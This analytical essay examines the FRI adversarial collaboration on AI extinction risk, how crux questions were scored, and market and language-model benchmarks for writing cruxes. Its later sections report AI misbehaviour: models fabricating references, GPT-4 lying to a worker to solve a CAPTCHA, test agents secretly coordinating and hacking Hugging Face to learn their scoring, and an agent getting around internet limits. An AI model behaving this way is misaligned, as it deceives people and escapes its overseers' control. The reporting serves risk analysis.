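After the tournament, some critics suggested that the superforecasters hadn't taken in the arguments for AI risk. So at the end of the collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Both camps gave similar accounts of the skeptical case: extinction would require a long series of failures, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. They also largely agreed on what the concerned camp's arguments were, including that progress is fast, alignment is hard, and competition makes developers careless.

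A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned camp's list omitted its first argument, which was that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. This argument arguably separates the camps most, so the skeptics may have understood the individual points without seeing why the other side started from such a high estimate of the risk.

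Even so, misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause. The skeptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could repeat most of what their opponents believed. Most members of each camp said they were satisfied with the other camp, but three concerned participants were dissatisfied.

### Events after 2030

Another explanation is that the camps disagree about things that will happen later, so a quiet 2030 wouldn't reassure someone who expects the danger in the 2040s. The concerned participants' answers support this. For all but two of the 2030 questions, their median estimate would still be between 16% and 33% if the event didn't happen. The exceptions were a conflict between China and Taiwan, at 10%, and the quick version of the METR question, at 12%, compared with 22.8% for the slow version.

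The skeptics have a similar problem in reverse. Their median estimate wouldn't go above 1.3% after any of the 2030 events, and they considered the most alarming ones very unlikely.

The camps agree that AI will probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, but they disagree about what comes next. Skeptics expected robotics to lag behind, some important tasks to still need people, and companies and governments to adopt new systems slowly. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% for the concerned camp. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned median was 2045 and the skeptical median was 2450, with three of the 11 skeptics answering "never".

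That 405-year difference is hard to interpret because the answers combine forecasts of how powerful AI will be with opinions about what counts as losing control. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers worry about AI, asked whether the question would count people who rely on AI advisers that serve them well, or people who gradually turn themselves into AIs. Some participants also didn't think displacement had to be bad.

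At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years. These were extinction, a fall in the population to less than half its 2023 level, and a collapse in average wellbeing to below 4 on a scale of 10, in each case because of AI. The camps' medians were:

| Any of these outcomes | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
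| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The skeptics' three periods add up to more than 30% because the medians come from different people. Rosenberg and colleagues take the last row as substantial evidence that the camps differ over timing, but the survey changed two things at once: the kind of outcome and the period. Separating them gives a less tidy picture:

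| | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 points |
| Any bad outcome by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 points |
| Any bad outcome in 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 points |

Including milder outcomes accounts for most of the narrowing if disagreement is measured as the ratio between the camps' probabilities, but it widens the gap in percentage points. Only extending the period narrows both. That supports the timing explanation for bad outcomes in general, but not for extinction itself, which the survey didn't ask about separately after 2100. Before 2100, the bad outcomes the skeptics considered most likely were collapses in wellbeing, such as a global surveillance state, and their median probabilities for the three routes to extinction were all 0.03% or less. Much of their 30% for the longer period may therefore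 consist of futures in which AI makes people miserable.

The LessWrong reader mentioned above also found the focus on extinction in FRI's study confusing. This reader broadly shared the concerned camp's views but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. On that view, people debating extinction would underestimate how much the camps have in common.

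Timing can't be the whole explanation either, because the growth question runs until 2070. It was much more informative to the concerned camp than any question that resolves in 2030, yet it still widened the disagreement between the typical pair.

### The burden of proof

Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within the next 80, while the concerned participants thought it was that humanity would continue to live safely alongside something much more intelligent than itself.

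A concerned participant called Teshi described the two approaches as "default-success" and "default-failure". In the first, people list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities. In the second, they list everything that must go right for humanity to survive. If a skeptic lists five necessary failures and gives each a 25% chance, extinction has a probability of about 0.1%. If a concerned person lists five necessary successes and gives each a 95% chance, survival has a probability of 77% and extinction 23%. These invented numbers are close to the two camps' real medians, and neither calculation includes an extreme assumption about any single step.

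They also show why one answer changes so little. The skeptic's estimate rises to 0.4% if one of their five failures happens, and the concerned person's estimate falls to about 19% if one of their five successes is assured, which still leaves a gap of more than 18 percentage points.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a difference in worldview, with the concerned camp more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that it would be a worldview only if the concerned participants reasoned the same way about other subjects, and that otherwise it might be special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone. The skeptics can therefore point to history, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain how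 it would happen.

The first reader accepted this but didn't think it helped the concerned camp much, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records who had listened to it for weeks. The reader also suspected that AI safety researchers have more reason for bias, since being right would make them some of the most important people in history. This is a fair reason to be cautious about the high estimates. But the superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolve within two years, a period in which things usually stay much the same, so their success is weaker evidence that they can tell when history is a poor guide.

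The collaboration can't settle this because participants debated only AI. FRI lists as an open question whether the same people would differ in the same way on another topic. The burden of proof describes well how the two estimates came to be so far apart, but nobody has yet tested whether it caused the gap.

### An ambiguous shutdown criterion

A LessWrong reader who welcomed the METR result also questioned the wording of the best crux, finding its third ability, avoiding deactivation in the wild, ambiguous. It could mean that an AI copies itself across several commercial cloud services, using different payment methods, and replaces any copy that is shut down, or that it breaks into secure private computing clusters. The reader thought the second would take a team of human engineers and, for AI systems that need specialised hardware, would be far harder than anything else in the question.

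FRI's criteria require AI models to "successfully resist attempts to shut them down" outside a controlled environment. Evaluators decide what counts as success, so either reading is possible. Wesley, a concerned participant, said his forecast would vary massively with what counted as resisting shutdown, and James, a skeptic, thought the abilities might exist only in a very weak form.

This ambiguity probably makes the question's score too high. If skeptics had the harder version in mind and concerned participants the easier one, 1% and 25% are partly forecasts of different events. VOD would still count the difference as a real disagreement that the answer will resolve. A yes on the easier version might not change the skeptics' forecasts, since they said they would go to 1% after something more frightening.

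Bad wording did lower some other scores. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Both camps thought it important, but the two questions directly about it scored zero for the median person in each camp. One asked for four peer-reviewed examples in different domains. Some participants thought these would be easy to produce, and Wesley said his answer depended almost entirely on who was judging.

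More time and clearer criteria changed the answers but didn't always improve them. After ten minutes, the concerned camp's median forecast was that two escalating disasters caused by AI would raise their risk estimate to 37%. After an hour, with the same thresholds and some clarifications, their median forecast was that the disasters would lower it to 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The four carefully worded questions had POM VODs of 5.35% (METR), 0.05% (US regulation), −0.89% (disasters) and −5.34% (growth). If large amounts of convergence had been missed because of rough wording, at least one of these questions should have shown it.

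### Questions nobody scored

FRI scored only a small part of the 250 ideas, which its staff chose by judgment. The best idea may be among the unscored ones, or nobody may have thought of it. Rosenberg and colleagues invite readers to find better cruxes than their top ones.

The formula for Yael's expected fall shows how good a question would need to be to halve a worried person's estimate on average. The absence of the question's alarming event by 2030 would have to remove at least half of that estimate. If it removed only half, the compromise probability of the event would have to be close to zero. If it removed the whole estimate, the compromise could be as high as half of the worried person's own forecast of the event. A few people may have such a question, but it is hard to imagine one for a camp whose members mostly expect the danger later.

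Several questions with moderate scores could achieve more together than any one alone. For the 72 pairs whose best convergent crux wasn't the METR question, 21 different questions ranked first, so there may be no single issue to find. Calculating the combined effect would require joint forecasts. Adding up the separate effects wouldn't work, because an AI that can evade shutdown is more likely in a world where AI also writes better AI.

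Participants may also have misjudged which questions would change their estimates. The median concerned participant expected to learn nothing about the risk from whether the US would require AI testing, and less than 0.5% of what there was to learn from whether it would adopt five of 12 proposed policies. Whether 15% of Americans would call AI the country's most important problem scored 0.13%. Yet when three concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, they cited regulation and people taking the risk more seriously. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this seems inconsistent. Perhaps no particular law or poll captured the general change in attitudes that these three noticed, or perhaps they learned how much such a change mattered to them only when it happened.

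## Check the scores against beliefs that really moved

VOI and VOD both depend on what forecasters say they would believe after a crux question resolves. The direct way to check is to wait for the answer and ask them again:

1. Record the forecaster's P(U), P(c), P(U|c) and P(U|not c).
2. Ask for P(U) again just before the answer arrives, so that earlier changes of mind don't count towards the crux.
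3. Ask once more shortly afterwards.
4. Compare the change with the one the forecaster predicted for that answer.

A second group should skip the predictions, because making them can itself change people's estimates.

Most of FRI's questions run until 2030 or later, so this check will take years. It will also leave much of what matters untested. CX30 reached the top of the 2030 ranking mostly because of how much one superforecaster expected to change their forecast after a yes, which that person considered very unlikely. If CX30 resolves no, researchers will be able to test only the same person's prediction for that outcome, a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%.

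### Psychologists who predicted their own change of mind

Psychology has a close equivalent, where teams of laboratories repeat well-known experiments to see whether the results hold up. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) analysed answers from 1,096 psychologists who had read summaries of up to three original studies and estimated the chance that each effect was more than trivially small. A randomly chosen group also read how the repeat experiment would work and predicted what their estimates would become after each of six possible results. Between a year and 18 months later, everyone saw the real results and estimated again.

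McDiarmid also calculated what each person should have concluded from their own starting beliefs if they fully trusted the new data. The averages, with predictions from the first group only, were:

| | Estimate before | Predicted estimate | Actual estimate | Ideal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data should lower confidence | 63% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| New data should raise confidence | 68% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

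The psychologists changed their beliefs slightly more than they had predicted after disappointing results and much more after encouraging ones. McDiarmid had expected people to change their minds less than they predicted, out of attachment to their beliefs. UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021), a summary of the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports that the psychologists were good at predicting their changes of belief. That description fits the disappointing results better than the encouraging ones.

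The error in the second row is larger on FRI's scale than in percentage points. The psychologists predicted that their estimates would rise by 2 points, and they rose by 12, six times as much. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so for these averages the predicted rise is worth about 0.001 bits and the actual rise about 0.05, or 40 times as much. A modest error in predicting one's future opinion can therefore badly misplace a question in a ranking.

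This somewhat supports the laboratory finding that people react too little to evidence they only imagine. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the psychologists started near 65% and the new evidence was a number that bore directly on the question. Averages can also agree when individuals are wrong in opposite directions. Still, it is reassuring that people with a stake in a finding did revise their beliefs. Among those who began equally confident, the more invested ones ended up only slightly more confident after disappointing results.

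### Market prices as a record of belief

Asking people again takes a long time, and few will answer often enough to show what changed their minds. Traders on a prediction market leave a continuous record. In CruxBench, Dai and colleagues used Polymarket prices in place of P(U) and proceeded as follows:

1. They started with 108,101 markets and kept 293. They removed sports, cryptocurrency and weather, along with markets that had little trading or ran for less than 60 days. They also dropped periods in which the price stayed within 10 points of 0% or 100%.
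2. For each market they picked a random period of up to 30 days, beginning in September 2025 or later. Eight language models received the question and up to ten news articles from before the period, and each wrote one crux that had to resolve within it.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with access to a news archive, decided whether each crux had resolved yes or no, and when. Another model checked the times. In a sample of about 20 cruxes per model, human checkers agreed with 92.6% of the results.
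4. They averaged the market price over the 24 hours before the crux resolved and the 24 hours after, and calculated the KL divergence between the two.
5. They averaged the 293 divergences for each model. A crux that nobody could resolve scored zero, so a model gained nothing by writing vague questions.

### Why one crux can't have a score

VOI averages over both possible answers, but only one of them happens. Suppose researchers can observe Ana's estimate of missing her flight but not her estimate that the train will be late. If the train is late, they see her estimate of missing the flight rise from 12% to 40%, a divergence of 0.363 bits. If the train is on time, they see it fall to 5%, a divergence of 0.042 bits. Her VOI is 0.106 bits, which they don't observe in either case.

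Now suppose they watch 100 travellers with Ana's beliefs, and those beliefs are accurate. About 20 trains are late and 80 are on time, so the average divergence is:

(20 × 0.363 + 80 × 0.042) / 100 = 0.106 bits

The researchers don't need to know P(c), because the two answers occur in the right proportions in real events. For the same reason, Dai and colleagues can estimate the average VOI of a model's cruxes, but not the VOI of any one of them.

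VOI is also the expected fall in entropy, so they could have averaged that instead. But individual falls in entropy vary more, so their average is usually less reliable in a small sample. Dai and colleagues found that KL divergence varied less in 78 of 121 simulated settings. Ranking the models by fall in entropy moves GPT-3.5 Turbo from last place to fourth and GPT-5.4 from third to sixth, although Claude Opus 4.6 remains first.

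### What the method assumes

The price has to represent what traders believe, and it mustn't drift predictably in one direction. The second assumption is easy to test, and on 2,088 pairs of prices from before and after a crux resolved, the later price was on average almost exactly the earlier one. The first has some support too. The median market price had a Brier score of 0.116 on these questions, compared with 0.195 for the best model's own forecasts. (The Brier score is the average squared error of a forecast, so zero is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25.)

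It is harder to attribute a price change to the crux, because the method counts any change during those 48 hours as the crux's effect, even if something unrelated happened on the same day. To see how much prices move anyway, Dai and colleagues calculated the score at every hour of each period and averaged the results, which gives the expected score for a crux resolving at a random time. This was 0.007 bits, nearly half the best model's score.

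The opposite error arises when the news comes out gradually. About 64% of the cruxes resolved no because the event hadn't happened by the deadline. Traders could see the deadline approaching and had probably already adjusted the price. An answer that arrives in stages is worth as much in total, on average, as one that arrives at once, but the benchmark counts only the last stage.

### The results

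| Source of the crux | Average score (bits) | 95% confidence interval | Cruxes that could be resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.020 | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.018 | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.016 | 86.0% |
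| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.015 | 92.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 | 93.9% |
| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 | – |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 | – |

Only the first three models did significantly better than random timing. The researchers used one-sided tests and didn't correct for running eight of them, so the evidence for Gemini and GPT-5.4 is fairly weak. The hindsight figure comes from choosing the hour with the largest price change in each period, which nobody could do in advance. The price moved an average of 2.7 points around Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, 1.9 points at random times, and 13.1 points at the hours chosen in hindsight.

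A market priced between 10% and 90% has between 0.47 and 1 bit of uncertainty, so the best model's average crux resolved roughly 2% or 3% of it. FRI's superforecasters expected their questions to resolve between 1% and 2% of the uncertainty on average. The questions were very different, but the figures suggest that low percentages are normal even when the ultimate question is only months away.

More capable models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.90 between their scores and Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. This correlation is based on eight models, and most of their scores lie within one another's margins of error.

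A few large price changes also strongly affect the total scores. One market was on whether the K-pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025. When the group announced its return on 12 November, four models had cruxes that resolved with the news, and each crux scored 0.502 bits. One of the four models was Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest in the test, and this crux supplied about a sixth of its total over all 293 questions. Claude Opus 4.6's crux, whether the group would appeal against a court ruling, scored 0.054 bits.

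### An arrest at the Louvre

Thieves stole jewels from the Louvre on 19 October 2025. Polymarket ran a market on whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year, and the price rose from about 24% to 43% on 25 October, when French authorities announced the arrest of two suspects.

| What the crux required | Models | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| An arrest, or an alternative such as identifying or charging a suspect | Five, including Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.135 |
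| An arrest and a formal charge | DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.002 |
| The recovery of a jewel | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0002 |
| A jewel appearing on the public market | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0002 |

Traders had already changed their estimates by the time formal charges came, four days after the arrests. Claude's and DeepSeek's questions were almost identical by a standard measure of similarity in meaning, but Claude's scored about 60 times as high because it used "or" where DeepSeek's used "and". Such differences were a common problem. Among pairs of very similar cruxes that both named a numerical threshold, 84% used different thresholds.

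DeepSeek's crux would still have informed someone who had missed the news. If they learned on 29 October that the police had charged a suspect, they would also have learned that there had been an arrest. The benchmark measures what the answer adds to what traders already know, so it favours questions that resolve when the news breaks.

FRI's scores measure the whole change from today's estimate to the estimate after the answer, including any change that comes before the question resolves. For CX50, that early change is large. A panel has up to two years after the million deaths to judge the world's response, and skeptics would surely have changed their minds before it voted. A check of beliefs in the days around the panel's decision might find almost no change, even though superforecasters said on average that a yes would raise their estimates steeply. Both results could be correct. A government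 that wants early warning should prefer a question that resolves at the first sign of trouble, even if its FRI score is lower.

### Does the answer improve anyone's forecast?

A price can move for bad reasons, so Dai and colleagues also tested whether the cruxes helped predict the final answer. Three other language models forecast each market twice using the same news articles, first without a crux and then with one crux and its eventual answer. Knowing how Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes resolved improved the forecasters' average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. Cruxes from all eight models improved the score, and those from models with higher benchmark scores tended to help more (a correlation of 0.65).

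GPT-5.4's cruxes helped only modestly, despite their third-place score. The researchers read them and found that many of the highest-scoring ones concerned public announcements and statements of intent. Traders react to such statements, but the statements are weaker evidence than actions or binding commitments. The same worry applies to AI-risk cruxes about what experts, companies or politicians say.

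A second check was less encouraging. Among markets that ended in yes, 32.4% of the cruxes had resolved yes, compared with 29.5% among markets that ended in no, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was 11 or 12 points for the three strongest models, but it was not distinguishable from zero for any one of them. This check can undervalue good cruxes because it treats a yes as a sign that the ultimate event will happen. A crux whose yes makes the event less likely counts against the model, so useful questions of the two kinds can cancel out.

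Final outcomes are also a poor guide to whether a change of belief was reasonable. If someone rightly raises an estimate from 10% to 20% after some news, the event will still not happen four times out of five, and the change will look like a mistake. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing the direction and size of a model's change with those of a human crowd's after the same news. Like the benchmark, this method assumes that the crowd reacted correctly.

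### Language models as question writers

FRI's interviews and question writing took so much labour that even a mediocre automatic source of candidate questions would be useful. Current models can write resolvable questions. Bosse and colleagues began with 2,500 texts, such as news articles and revenue forecasts for large American companies. One AI agent proposed questions from each text, a second wrote the resolution criteria, and others rejected any question that did not get the top rating for quality, clarity and ease of resolution. The system then resolved the remaining questions itself. An expert checked 100 of these resolutions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four that were wrong.

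Writing questions whose answers matter is harder than writing questions that can be resolved. In the market test, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote resolvable cruxes 93.9% of the time, second only to Claude Opus 4.6, but came last on informativeness. Filtering a model's output for clear wording would therefore keep many questions from which forecasters would learn little.

Bosse and colleagues found that breaking a question into parts improved an AI forecaster's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. So a model's subquestions can improve its forecasts even if they aren't the best ones to wait for. Quick human forecasts were FRI's weakest filter, and extinction researchers would rely on them more if they had models write several hundred cruxes and asked people to forecast each one quickly.

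### Predicting where forecasts will differ

FRI's interviews also rely on people being able to name in advance the issues their opinions depend on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, from October 2026, tests the equivalent ability in language models. It defines a crux as a factual question on which several forecasts by the same model disagree and whose answer could have changed the forecasts' conclusions.

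The test used 59 games in an American college basketball tournament and 15 questions from Metaculus. For each game, the researchers had a model produce nine complete forecasts from a fixed set of scouting reports on the two teams. They compared every pair of forecasts and extracted the facts on which the two disagreed. Separately, they gave the model all the reports and asked which disputed facts would decide the outcome.

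Each list supplied 25 cruxes. Software grouped together cruxes that asked about the same fact, and the researchers counted the groups that contained entries from both lists. For comparison, they shuffled the labels showing which list each crux had come from and counted again. If the model had predicted its disagreements well, the real overlap should have been at least as high as the shuffled one:

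| | Groups with cruxes from both lists | Same, with labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus questions | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The overlap was lower than the shuffled figure in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 Metaculus questions. For Iowa State's game against Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would decide the game. The forecasts actually differed on facts such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

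Part of the difference is stylistic, since the predicted cruxes were usually general and the discovered ones usually included a number. When the researchers asked for more specific predictions, the gap in the basketball test narrowed from 24.7 points to 16.4. But the overlap stayed at about 17%, so the predictions were no closer to the real disagreements.

Extracting cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better than asking in advance. The overlap was 18.8% in the basketball test, against 25.1% when shuffled, and slightly exceeded the shuffled figure on Metaculus. For human forecasters, that would suggest reading their written reasons as well as asking what would change their minds. In the adversarial collaboration, some people also changed their estimates for reasons involving subjects their camp had scored low.

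The result has important limits. Every crux counts equally, so a model may have missed only facts that would hardly have changed its forecast. The paper leaves weighting by VOI to future work. A language model judged whether two cruxes matched, and nobody compared its judgments with people's. On the Metaculus questions, the forecasts drew on web searches that the predicting model never saw, and repeating the predictions changed the gap by about 10 points. Most of the forecasts came from small models. Finally, one model's forecasts differ because of chance and which pages it read, while concerned experts and skeptics differ in their whole view of the subject.

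### Would any of this work for extinction?

A market on extinction wouldn't measure belief, because nobody could collect the winnings if extinction happened. Even if the price did reflect skeptics' beliefs, the benchmark excludes markets that stay below 10%, so it would have left this one out. The evidence that cruxes can move real beliefs therefore comes from questions that were uncertain and close to being resolved.

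A price also combines everyone's beliefs into one number. Participants in the adversarial collaboration were split over whether explosive economic growth would raise or lower their estimates of AI risk. If such growth happened, a price reflecting all their views might barely move, even though most of them had changed their minds and the camps might be further apart. Dai and colleagues did ask the models for questions that would make two disagreeing forecasters more likely to agree. Their score can't test whether the models succeeded, because it measures information, not discrimination.

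Researchers could adapt the design by replacing the market with a panel from each camp. They would ask both panels for P(U) just before and just after each crux resolved, then average the change in disagreement over many cruxes. This would avoid VOD's reliance on a compromise between the camps' forecasts of c, because real events would determine whether each crux resolved yes or no.

The panels would also have to answer at random times, to show how much their estimates move when no crux has resolved. This matters a great deal at low probabilities. The superforecaster in the trees study went from 0.1% to 0.4% between surveys without any crux resolving. That is a move of 0.0037 bits, more than the 0.0029 bits expected from the highest-scoring answer on CX30.

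Averaging would also be less effective. The benchmark had 293 different ultimate questions, so an odd week in one market hardly affected the rest. In an extinction study, every crux would concern the same U, and one alarming month could change the panels' answers around a dozen cruxes at once. The best question in the adversarial collaboration was expected to narrow a 22.7-point gap by about one point, and a panel study would need a very large number of cruxes to detect an effect of that size.

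## Compare the chosen questions with events since 2023

A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve yes on any day before the deadline but usually can't resolve no until the deadline passes. Checking FRI's questions in late 2026 will therefore turn up some possible yeses and almost no noes. Scoring forecasts on only those questions would favour the camp that gave higher probabilities, which was usually the concerned experts.

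The table compares six questions with events up to October 2026. The probabilities are group averages from July 2023, except for the replication crux, which uses the two camps' medians from the adversarial collaboration. The last column applies the published criteria to public events, but a panel or a forecasting platform could rule differently.

| Question | Skeptics' P(c) | Concerned experts' P(c) | State in October 2026 |
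|---|---|---|---|
| ZD30: a leading lab's AI deceives people | 32% | 66% | Met, if read literally |
| ZA50: developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 38% | 54% | Disputable |
| Replication crux: evaluators find AI that can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | Unmet |
| VL30: deep learning revenue keeps doubling | 33% | 17% | Cannot be judged yet |
| EX30: AI makes purchases on its own | 35% | 54% | Cannot be judged |
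| STQ9: AI passes the Turing test in the bet | 43% | 57% | Unmet |

### Invented references as a warning shot

The expert behind ZD30 imagined an AI system doing something bad or deceptive after its release, and an investigation finding that it wasn't a mistake. In the version that McCaslin and colleagues published, any one of three things is enough for a yes by 2030:

1. A system from one of the top three AI labs does something its designers didn't intend, and an inquiry by the company, a government or an independent regulator reports that it deceived, or may have deceived, its developers or deployers. Passive concealment counts.
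2. Such an action causes at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel concludes that the system was hiding its plans or deceiving people about them.
3. A top lab publicly reports that a state-of-the-art system it created engaged in "deceptive" behaviour or something equivalent.

The damage threshold is low. For comparison, the question writers note that a non-fatal workplace injury costs a British employer about $14,000.

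The third condition is even looser, because it doesn't require damage, an inquiry or a release. OpenAI arguably met it in September 2024, when the *OpenAI o1 System Card* reported that a monitoring program had flagged fewer than 1% of the new model's answers as deceptive. In some of these, a user had asked for references that the model couldn't look up, and it made up plausible ones even though its written reasoning indicated that they might not exist.

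Even before the survey, in March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had told a hired worker during a safety test that it had a vision impairment, to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. The superforecasters still gave ZD30 only a 32% chance four months later, so they probably had something more serious in mind. They also said that a yes would multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 3.2 on average, which is hard to believe if the yes came from a model inventing a book title. The experts' factor was only 1.1, perhaps because they expected reports like these.

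If ZD30 counts as a yes, the Bayes factor favours the experts by about 2 to 1. But some of that advantage may come from reading the third condition closely, which has little to do with understanding AI risk.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

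METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

This is much closer to what the expert behind ZD30 had in mind. The agents did something their designers didn't intend, and the company investigated. The first condition depends on whether OpenAI in effect concluded that the agents may have deceived it. The agents used an unapproved message board while the testers believed they were isolated, which looks like passive concealment. METR's opinion alone wouldn't be enough, because METR is not the developer, a government or a regulator.

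### Stopping the agents without shutting down the model

ZA50 began as one expert's idea of a conflict that causes people to shut down an AI system. The final criteria have two parts. The system must display at least one of seven behaviours:

- acquiring a large amount of computing power
- opening or taking over a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
- trying to manipulate people into acting for it
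- infiltrating the controls of infrastructure or a factory
- acquiring or interfering with weapons
- spreading itself, or getting around attempts to restrict it
- hacking

The AI must do so autonomously, its developers must then try to disable or destroy it, and it must have cost at least $5 million to develop. The paper gives $35 million as the estimated training cost of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, so almost any leading model would meet the cost requirement.

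The Hugging Face attack satisfies the first part, although someone could object that the agents had been given a hacking task. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The second part is harder to judge because it depends on what "system" means. OpenAI contained the agents and later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Containing the agents disabled the system if the word refers to that group of agents, but not if it refers to the trained model behind them, which would be intact and able to run again the next day.

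A closer case came in September, when an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access and OpenAI stopped the run. OpenAI also said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). A model that can't use tools has lost some of its abilities, at least temporarily, so a lenient judge could answer yes.

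Days later, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Shelving the release doesn't meet the criteria, because a company can withhold a model from the public and still run it internally.

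A strict judge could therefore answer no to ZA50 despite a large, coordinated attack on a real company, several pauses and a cancelled release. The expert assumed that an alarming conflict would end in a shutdown. Developers have strong commercial reasons to retrain and restrict a valuable model before they consider destroying it, so they may never take the one action the question requires.

The criteria can also fail in the opposite direction. The title of Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior* asks about a shutdown caused by the behaviour, but FRI's criteria and Manifold's question of the same title only require the shutdown to come after it. GPT-4's lie to the hired worker was arguably an attempt to manipulate a person into acting for it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025 because a newer model had replaced it, although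 other developers could still use it. Once OpenAI completely retires a model like that, someone could argue that ZA50 has resolved yes, even though the retirement wouldn't change anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

Replacing "after" with "because of" would exclude ordinary retirements. Covering the events of 2026 would also require stating whether the system is the model or a group of agents, and whether a pause counts.

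### The replication crux after July 2026

The adversarial collaboration's strongest crux resolves yes only if METR or a similar group finds that leading AI systems can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The published accounts of the Hugging Face attack describe an intrusion and extensive unapproved coordination, but they don't include a finding that the agents had all three abilities, so the crux is unmet.

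Rosenberg and colleagues explain why the question seemed useful to both camps. Theoretical arguments usually didn't persuade the skeptics, but they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. An answer of "no" would reassure the concerned participants, because AI would have improved for years without these abilities becoming apparent.

The attack complicates both expectations because it demonstrated something dangerous but doesn't count towards a yes. If the crux resolves no, the concerned participants won't have had the quiet years they imagined. Yael, for example, expected a no to lower her estimate by 3.5 points, but a no that follows an attack by several hundred agents may not reassure her that much.

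The camps could also interpret the attack differently. A skeptic could say that the testers told the agents to hack and the agents went too far. Someone more concerned could say that the agents had a narrow goal and broke into a company because information there would help them achieve it, as instrumental convergence predicts. METR's view of the motive is consistent with both accounts.

The event has not happened so far, but this is weak evidence about which camp is right. If each camp thought the event equally likely in any year between June 2023 and the end of 2030, the concerned camp's 25% would imply an 88% chance of reaching October 2026 without it, and the skeptics' 1% would imply more than 99%. The evidence therefore favours the skeptics by only about 1.1 to 1, and by less if the concerned participants expected the danger towards the end of the decade.

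### Revenue that doesn't count

VL30 resolves yes only if revenue from deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, at least doubles over every two-year period between 2023 and 2030. At least one of four market research companies must report this: Fortune Business Insights, BBC Research, Allied Market Research or Grand View Research. The question is unusual because it can resolve no early but can resolve yes only at the end of that period.

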